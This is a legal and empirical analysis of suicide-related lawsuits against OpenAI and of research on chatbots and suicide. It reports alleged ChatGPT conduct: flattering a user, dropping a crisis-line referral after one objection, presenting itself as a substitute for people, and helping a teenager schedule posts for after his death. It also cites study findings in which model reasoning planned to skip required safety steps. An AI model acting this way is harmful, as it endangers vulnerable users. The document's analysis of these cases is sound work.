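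The lawyers' dates don't always support their claims. They say that OpenAI's update of late April 2025 made GPT-4o even more agreeable, and that by the end of the month its replies to Alice had become servile. But their example, in which ChatGPT took Alice's side against her girlfriend's mother, is from April 21, four days before the update. This mistake may help the family, because the earlier date suggests that GPT-4o flattered Alice before the update too.

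They also count about 41 occasions between January 2024 and July 2025 on which Alice expressed suicidal thoughts. This count is more useful than the totals in the Raine case because it covers only what the user disclosed. The average is a little over two a month, and a system that checked each message in isolation could treat them as unrelated. But ChatGPT's memory had allegedly stored her suicidal thoughts, so OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it had no way to connect them.

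### The last two days

On July 1, Alice told ChatGPT that she had wanted to attempt suicide the day before and that she had the means with her. ChatGPT suggested a crisis line. When she answered that crisis lines hang up on people or call the police, it agreed that for people like her, calling one could feel "downright dangerous." This is probably the most damaging reply in the case, because ChatGPT dropped the right suggestion after one objection. It allegedly did much the same with Amaurie Lacey, dropping its hesitation when he offered a harmless reason for his question.

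The lawyers write in their opening pages that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened. Later they acknowledge that ChatGPT gave Alice the crisis number again that evening and told her to reach out to someone. It also wrote, "I won't help you die." The lawyers object that it kept ending its replies by inviting her to stay and talk.

Alice's final exchange with ChatGPT began at 3:58 p.m. on July 2, although the headline of CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* places it at night. She was afraid that her partner would leave her. ChatGPT suggested that the partner was seeing someone else, when the partner was with her family at her father's house. It also claimed to remember what had happened between them: "You remember what actually happened. So do I." The lawyers say it gave no crisis referral in this exchange.

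They emphasize its last words, "I'm with you," quoting them on the first page as if ChatGPT had been endorsing her death. But ChatGPT had just asked whether she wanted to "clap back," go silent or scream into the void, so it was evidently talking about the quarrel. The title it gave one of the July 1 chats, "Trying Again Together," could also refer to the relationship, since ChatGPT generates titles automatically. The log should show whether it does. The lawyers also say in the opening pages that Alice died hours after ChatGPT wrote that in her place it would probably feel "maybe this is just the end." But their detailed account gives no time for this reply and seems to place it at least a day before her death.

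OpenAI will probably argue that the quarrel, not the chatbot, led to Alice's death. A friend was on the way to see her that day, but Alice told the friend not to come. The lawyers' account doesn't suggest that ChatGPT advised this. The lawyers have a better argument in that ChatGPT had been offering itself for weeks as a substitute for the people around her. On June 1, when she wrote that she was considering ways to die, it told her she needed someone to sit with her and added, "Let me be that person."

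### How Carrier's claims differ from Lacey's

Carrier makes seven claims, all of which also appear in Lacey: strict liability for the design and for the missing warnings, negligence on the same two grounds, unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action. She omits only Lacey's claim of negligence per se, which rests on California's criminal ban on aiding suicide.

Her lawyers moved the criminal statute into the unfair competition claim, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice because it breaks some other law. They also added the rule against practicing psychotherapy without a license, as in Shamblin. The theory is safer there, but Carrier loses the presumption of carelessness, cannot get damages on that claim, and would still have to show that OpenAI acted deliberately. But Alice paid a monthly fee for ChatGPT, so her mother can show the financial loss that Cedric Lacey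 may not be able to show.

The announcements suggest that the firms haven't decided how to use criminal law. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026) leaves out the allegations of assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter that Tech Justice Law Project (2025) had listed for the first seven suits. Both allegations reappeared in October, when Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib suit and two suits by survivors.

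The bigger change is in the evidence against Sam Altman. In 2025 the lawyers relied mainly on press reports. In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial, and former insiders testified under oath. Carrier's lawyers quote Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, as saying Altman lied to her about a model's safety review. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that he launched GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, without review by the company's safety board. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, described "a consistent pattern of lying."

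The quoted testimony could help Carrier show that Altman personally took part in safety decisions, which she must do to hold him liable. But none of it is about suicide or clearly about the launch of GPT-4o. Her lawyers will need to question the same witnesses about that one week in May 2024.

Their argument is weaker when they use Altman's words as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger. They quote his remark that people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet." Altman said this on a podcast about three weeks after Alice died. By "that," he meant whether such chats should have the legal confidentiality of a conversation with a therapist.

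### The injunction

Cedric Lacey's suit also seeks an order to change ChatGPT. Carrier's lawyers make specific demands, which also cover the models that came after GPT-4o.

| Demand | What it might have changed for Alice |
|---|---|
| End conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up | It would have cut off several chats between April and July 2025. |
| Refuse questions about methods in a way no user can get around | It would have covered questions she asked in April. |
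| Display prominent warnings about psychological dependence | This is uncertain, because she knew that ChatGPT was not sentient and grew attached anyway. |
| Stop marketing GPT-4o and later models without safety disclosures | Probably little, since she was already a user. |
| Submit to an independent monitor's audit every quarter | Nothing directly, though audits could show whether the other measures worked. |

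The demand for an automatic cutoff is the most important and the most debatable. On July 1 Alice wrote that she didn't know whether she wanted to make it through the night. Just closing the chat at that moment would have left her alone with the thought. A cutoff that connected her to a person would be much easier to defend, but the lawyers don't ask for one.

The lawyers list the injunction again under the unfair competition claim, with different terms. There they also ask that OpenAI delete models and training data built from the chats of Alice and other vulnerable users. This has some precedent, since the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy algorithms trained on improperly collected data. But those systems were small, and deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be far more drastic. The demand is missing from the final list, so the lawyers may not expect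 to get it.

In the law center's notice, Kristie Carrier argues for the injunction by comparing ChatGPT with early cars, which had no seatbelts until manufacturers had to add them for safety. The safeguards requested in the notice would likewise be there "by default," as seatbelts are in every car. The comparison is a fair criticism of several changes OpenAI has made since Alice died, because a parent has to turn them on.

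### Mathias Habib

Mathias was 15 and lived in Rabieh, Lebanon, the youngest of five children. He started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. He was then probably 12 or just 13, and OpenAI's minimum age is 13. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family with the Social Media Victims Law Center, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to earlier illness, as it can with Adam Raine and Alice Carrier.

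The Egyptian newspaper Youm7's report on the complaint, *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026), dates the change in his chats to January 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, the change came after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT allegedly took on the role of a philosophy mentor and began raising dark ideas about existence. It also described the death of Seneca, another Stoic, admiringly.

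The lawyers say that ChatGPT led Mathias into these subjects unprompted. That can only be partly true, since he brought up the book, and the chat log will be needed to establish who raised the later subjects. Youm7 mentions Nietzsche, Camus, Epicurus and Schopenhauer, none of whom was a Stoic, so the conversations evidently moved well beyond his book. Camus wrote about suicide and argued against it. If ChatGPT presented Camus's question about suicide to a lonely-sounding 15-year-old and left out his answer, the lawyers can fairly call that a distortion.

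His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in only three sessions. Eudaimonia is Greek for a good life and is often translated as "flourishing." The count is weak evidence, because the words are harmless and the total doesn't separate Mathias's words from ChatGPT's. But Mathias had also written on the back of one of his paintings that "the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." That suggests the vocabulary of the chats had entered his thinking, though the book could also have contributed.

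The family's strongest evidence comes from two nights. At about 2:10 a.m. on March 30, Mathias allegedly asked ChatGPT outright whether he should end his life. Youm7 reports that about six minutes later it answered with a phrase describing true freedom. ChatGPT usually replies within seconds, so there may be other messages in the gap, and a jury would need them to know what the phrase referred to. Even so, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone after his question. On April 22, the night he died, he said he wanted posts to appear on social media after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped him schedule them.

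OpenAI's free speech defense is stronger here than in Lacey if the family attacks the philosophy. Any library has Seneca's works, and a verdict against a chatbot for discussing them would worry even people who have no sympathy for OpenAI. The defense is weaker for the two nights. A teacher whose pupil asked whether he should kill himself would stop the lesson, and a jury can hold ChatGPT to something like that standard without judging any philosopher.

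### What OpenAI changed

By the time Mathias asked that question, OpenAI had been revising ChatGPT's safeguards for months. On September 16, 2025, Altman wrote that the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with users under 18, even in creative writing. He added that if a minor had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

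| Date | Change | Could it have helped Mathias? |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts to parents when reviewers see signs of acute distress | Only if a parent had linked an account to his |
| October 3, 2025 | An update to GPT-5, trained to recognize distress better | Yes |
| December 18, 2025 | Rules for users under 18 in the Model Spec | Yes, if the system treated him as a minor |
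| January 20, 2026 | Age prediction, which estimates from a user's behavior whether they are under 18 and applies stricter settings | Yes, though it should have been unnecessary if OpenAI had his age |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Only if he had been using it |

The parental controls let a parent set quiet hours and switch off memory, but not read the chats. They only help if a parent is worried enough to set them up. Charbel Habib told reporters that the family had not been worried, so he probably hadn't set them up. OpenAI might blame the parents for this, but that would be a poor and unkind argument, because warnings are meant for people who don't know about a risk. The father has said that his son would never have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk, which is the kind of testimony a failure-to-warn claim needs.

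His lawyers allege that ChatGPT knew how old Mathias was. If his account held his real age, he should have had the stricter settings whether or not age prediction worked. If he gave a false birth date at sign-up, the question is why the new system failed to identify a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT for his homework for three years. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general who sued the same day as the Habibs call some of the company's guardrails easy to circumvent, but by the family's account, Mathias didn't circumvent anything.

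### Was the fault in GPT-4o alone?

Press accounts of the complaint don't name the model Mathias used. GPT-4o had been available only to paying users since August 2025 and left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, so he could have used it at the start of his philosophical conversations if he had a subscription. On March 30 and April 22, he was almost certainly talking to a GPT-5 series model. Tech Justice Law's announcement mentions GPT-4o only in describing the coordinated proceeding that the new cases are expected to join.

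That makes Habib a test of the earlier suits. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as the safer model, claiming significant progress over GPT-4o on sycophancy and emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers for Lacey and Carrier would naturally want to use GPT-5 as proof that a safer design was possible. OpenAI can then show the jury the Habib complaint, in which two of the same firms allege that what was probably a GPT-5 model did much the same thing to a healthy teenager. If the safer design also failed, it might not have saved Alice or Amaurie either.

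The families can avoid this difficulty by defining the safer alternative as any chatbot that reliably stops once a user asks about ending their life. GPT-4o and its successors allegedly lacked that safeguard, so improvements in how the newer model talks to users would matter little. But the families would have to give up the November petition's useful claim that the cases concern a single version of ChatGPT.

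Habib may also be the stronger case for punitive damages. When Amaurie died, no family had yet sued OpenAI over a suicide. By April 2026 the company had been answering such suits for eight months and had publicly described what ChatGPT should do when a minor is suicidal. But the same record shows that OpenAI was working on the problem, which is hard to reconcile with conscious disregard. Much depends on what OpenAI learned from its own tests about how well the new measures worked.

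### Later fixes as evidence

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an incident as evidence of negligence or other culpable conduct. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear that a jury might see them as an admission of fault.

The rule has a large exception. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man hurt in an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer had since switched to iron. The state's supreme court let the jury hear about the switch, holding that section 1151 does not cover strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep one jury from learning of the repair. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court extended the exception to warnings a company adds later.

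Carrier and Lacey can therefore use OpenAI's later changes to support their strict liability claims but not to prove negligence. Jurors would have to consider the evidence for the first set of claims and ignore it for the second. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families will lose the strict liability claims and most of this evidence. They could still introduce some of it for another purpose, such as showing that a safeguard had been feasible if OpenAI denied it. Families suing in federal court are worse off, because the federal rule has barred such evidence in product cases since 1997.

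The evidence also has to apply to the person who died. Parental controls would not have helped a 24-year-old living on her own, so they are relevant to Amaurie and not to Alice. The withdrawal of GPT-4o is relevant to both, but it may be weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI said it withdrew the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that was the real reason, the withdrawal was not a safety measure and is weak evidence of a defect.

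Section 1151 is hardly an obstacle for the Habibs, because it covers only measures taken after the event, and every change in the table came before Mathias died. They can use all of these changes, even in a negligence claim, to show what OpenAI knew and what it could do. For the same reason, Carrier and Lacey can cite OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic update in April 2025, before either death. The section also does not obviously cover written admissions, such as the company's statement in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

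### OpenAI's response

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a detailed answer to either complaint. It will probably reuse its defenses from the Raine case, including the argument that ChatGPT gave referrals to crisis lines. Alice's lawyers have made that argument easier by describing the referrals she received. The Habibs mention no referrals in their published allegations, so OpenAI will need the rest of Mathias's log to make the same argument.

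The company could also argue that neither case belongs in California. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), families from Norway and Sweden sued a California manufacturer over heart valves, and the state's supreme court agreed that the cases should be heard in Scandinavia, where the patients had lived and most of the medical evidence was. Alice's doctors are in Canada, and the police who examined Mathias's devices are in Lebanon. But OpenAI made the decisions about ChatGPT's design in San Francisco, its terms generally send disputes to courts there, and it has argued for keeping such cases before one San Francisco judge.

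## What studies and OpenAI's own figures show about chatbots and suicide

Any court that tries one of these cases will have to consider whether chatbots can contribute to suicide at all (general causation) and whether ChatGPT contributed to the particular death (specific causation). The terms come from lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, in which plaintiffs typically use population studies to argue general causation and medical evidence to argue specific causation.

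The families may need less scientific evidence than people who blame a drug for an illness, because judges already accept that words can contribute to a suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had urged her boyfriend, by text and phone, to end his life. Prosecutors didn't need a statistical study to convict her. But her boyfriend loved her, and OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's words don't have the same power.

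### How many users talk to ChatGPT about suicide

OpenAI published its main estimate of how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking on October 27, 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.15% of that is just over a million people a week.

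To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, checked them with outside experts and used a detection system to look for matches in users' real conversations. False alarms are a serious problem when measuring something rare. If 1,500 in every million users really showed signs of planning suicide, a system that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would add almost 1,000 false cases. It would also miss people who only hint at such plans. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

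The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made any of these people worse. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024 and that 4.6 million planned an attempt. Some of them were bound to message a chatbot with tens of millions of American users.

OpenAI also graded its models' replies. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October version of GPT-5 followed the company's rules 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had picked because they were likely to go wrong.

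OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, so the results are not independent. It also deliberately chose hard cases, so a 9% failure rate on the test does not mean that 9% of suicidal users get bad answers. The experts agreed with one another about whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

The comparison with GPT-4o is probably the most useful figure for the families, since most of the early suits blame that model. But the post doesn't give the starting rate, so a 52% cut could mean a drop from 60% to 29% or from 4% to 2%.

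OpenAI's newer figures mostly cover topics other than suicide. In February 2026 OpenAI put its weekly users at more than 900 million but did not update the share who discuss suicide. Its first report on teenagers, released on October 7, 2026, found that they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), adds that in chats where a break reminder appeared, nearly half the teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes.

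An average is little help to a jury in understanding Adam Raine, who allegedly spent hours a day on ChatGPT. The lawsuits are about unusual users, and 2% of a million teenagers is still 20,000 people.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might harm them, so many simulate the teenager instead. The largest recent test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), started from 106 scenarios that clinicians wrote about users aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots, and another model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers also copied conversations at key moments and continued them in different ways, so that the same simulated teenager accepted help in one copy and refused it in another.

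The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with chatbots. In about half of them, an added instruction told the chatbot that it was talking to a teenager and should put safety first. The failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it. But the instruction made no difference when the signs of suicide risk were indirect. The chatbots failed to address those signs 52% of the time with or without it.

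The chatbots did worse when the teenager resisted. Without the instruction, a teenager's refusal of outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points. Some of the chatbots save the reasoning they generate before a reply. In 6% of the cases examined, this text mentioned the risk but included a plan to skip or delay a required step, almost always because the teenager had already refused. In Alice Carrier's log, ChatGPT allegedly responded similarly, suggesting a crisis line and then backing away from it when she objected.

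The failure rates reflect a stricter standard than they appear to, because Mock and colleagues count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any copy of that scenario. No teenagers checked whether the dialogue was realistic, and 20 exchanges is very short compared with Adam's seven months of chats. The differences between chatbots may be more useful in court than the overall rate. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That range suggests developers have a good deal of control over how their models respond to a teenager in trouble, although results from a 2026 model can't prove what was feasible when Adam was alive.

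*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) graded simulated conversations turn by turn and found that concerning replies increased as the conversations went on. The increase came earlier and was sharper when the simulated user sought to depend on the chatbot. Some conversations hardly got worse, and others deteriorated and then recovered. This supports the families' claim that long chats are riskier, but it also means that length alone doesn't make a chat dangerous.

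Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* comes closer to showing what a family would see, because the nonprofit's testers used ordinary ChatGPT accounts. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in the summer of 2026, about half before OpenAI launched its mode for teenagers on August 18 and half after. Psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts should get a crisis resource. For the ones about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline 88% of the time before the launch and 77% after.

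The testers also spent up to an hour explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on each of more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, but Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer.

The clinical reviewers judged much of what ChatGPT wrote after the launch to be sound, and it recommended turning to a trusted adult more often than before. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused the drop in hotline referrals. Amaurie, Adam and Mathias all died before the launch, so the test is more relevant to the injunctions their families want than to what caused their deaths.

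### What happens to real users

Studies of real users are harder to do than tests with simulated teenagers, in which a bad reply injures nobody. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in total. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of their replies to these messages and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

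This is good evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage real people to harm themselves. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers sought out users who said they had been harmed and kept only logs with signs of delusion.

A survey can reach more typical users, but it relies on their memories. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Without the chats, nobody can tell how many of these respondents were describing a role-play, a joke or a misunderstanding.

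The review also describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. OpenAI can use this finding to argue that heavy use is a symptom of the illness that led to the suicide. The finding is also consistent with the families' account, since a depressed person may turn to a chatbot and then get worse because of it.

Some users clearly benefit from chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which people who used an AI chatbot had significantly fewer symptoms than people on a waiting list. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* mentions a few studies in which chatbots designed for mental health improved users' symptoms. These results don't show that ChatGPT prevents suicides, because it is a general-purpose product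 and almost any attention may help more than a waiting list.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* treats many of the benefits as real, but says that a minority of users seem to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Most of this evidence fits that account. If it is correct, ChatGPT could be preventing some suicides while contributing to others.

### The deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

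Many ChatGPT users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The petition to coordinate the cases, released by San Francisco Superior Court, puts ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. The national suicide rate was 13.7 per 100,000 people in 2024, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths:

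67,700,000 × 13.7 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 9,275 a year

That is about 25 a day. The estimate is rough, partly because ChatGPT's users differ in age from the country as a whole. Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%* gives a rate of 15.2 for people aged 15 to 34, and using that rate would raise the total to about 10,290.

Even if all 33 coordinated lawsuits were about Americans who died in a single year, there would be only one suit for every 281 expected deaths. If 1% of the people who died had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, about 93 families a year could find such a conversation in their relative's account.

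The same number of lawsuits is therefore compatible with very different effects:

| Effect of ChatGPT on its users' risk | Suicides a year among US users |
|---|---|
| Lowers it by 5% | 8,811 |
| None | 9,275 |
| Raises it by 1% | 9,368 |
| Doubles it | 18,550 |

In every row there are far more deaths than lawsuits. How many families sue depends largely on whether they get into the account, hear about the other cases and find a lawyer, and many never see the chats. So the number of lawsuits, whether small or growing, is not evidence of whether ChatGPT is safe or causes suicides.

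National statistics are a better test, though only of a large effect. KFF counts 49,476 suicides in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. If ChatGPT had doubled the risk for all its American users, the national total should have risen by around 19%, which would be hard to miss. But the total fell by almost 500 between 2023 and 2024 alone, so an extra 200 deaths a year could easily go unnoticed.

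Doubling the risk is especially important in court. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the Ninth Circuit applied California law to a drug that families blamed for birth defects, and held that statistics could prove their case only if the drug had more than doubled the risk. If the increase is smaller, any one injury would probably have happened anyway. The families suing OpenAI almost certainly can't show a doubling across all users. They might show it for a narrower group, such as depressed teenagers who chat for hours every day, but they would need a study of that group.

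### Why the base rate does not refute a single case

*Daubert* is a problem mainly for plaintiffs who have only statistics, and these families have chat logs. The base rate explains why many people who die by suicide will have used ChatGPT, but not why ChatGPT allegedly gave Amaurie Lacey instructions that he used within hours. A carmaker whose brakes failed can't defend itself by pointing out that thousands of Americans die in crashes every year.

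The base rate should weaken some families' cases more than others. Plenty of lonely people have long, affectionate conversations with a chatbot and come to no harm, so a log of only affectionate conversation is weak evidence that the chatbot caused a death. A log is much stronger evidence if it includes a reply that may have changed what the person did next. For example, Adam Raine allegedly wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family would find it, and ChatGPT asked him not to.

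Even then, a chat log can't show what the person would have done after a better reply. California's rule on suicide as an intervening cause may also require evidence of an uncontrollable impulse.

### The missing data

OpenAI has most of the records that could help answer the general question, but it generally doesn't know which users later died. The federal government's National Death Index lets approved health researchers match names against death records.

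With both sets of records, independent researchers could compare suicidal users who got different versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI already tests versions on its users. Common Sense Media's testers were simulating a psychotic crisis when they were asked to choose between two responses from "a new version of ChatGPT." If OpenAI assigned versions at random and kept each user on the same one, the comparison would avoid the problem that sicker people may chat more.

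Such a study could be large enough to be useful. OpenAI's 0.15% figure implies that about 100,000 Americans a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The CDC figures for 2024 work out to roughly one suicide for every 94 adults who planned an attempt. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 100,000 would die by suicide within a year, though the real number would be lower because some people would be flagged by mistake. If half of them used each version and the deaths split 600 to 400, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

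The study would also link people's most private conversations to their names, so it would need strict limits on who could see the data. Judge Schulman could order something less intrusive in discovery, such as monthly counts of flagged conversations for each model. Those counts would test the Raines' allegation that crisis conversations rose sharply after May 2024. Human review is unlikely to provide the missing evidence. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

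Coroners and police have information that OpenAI lacks, because they investigate suicides and sometimes examine the person's phone. They could routinely record whether the person had discussed suicide with a chatbot. That would replace the guess of one in a hundred with a real figure and include cases where the family never contacts a lawyer.
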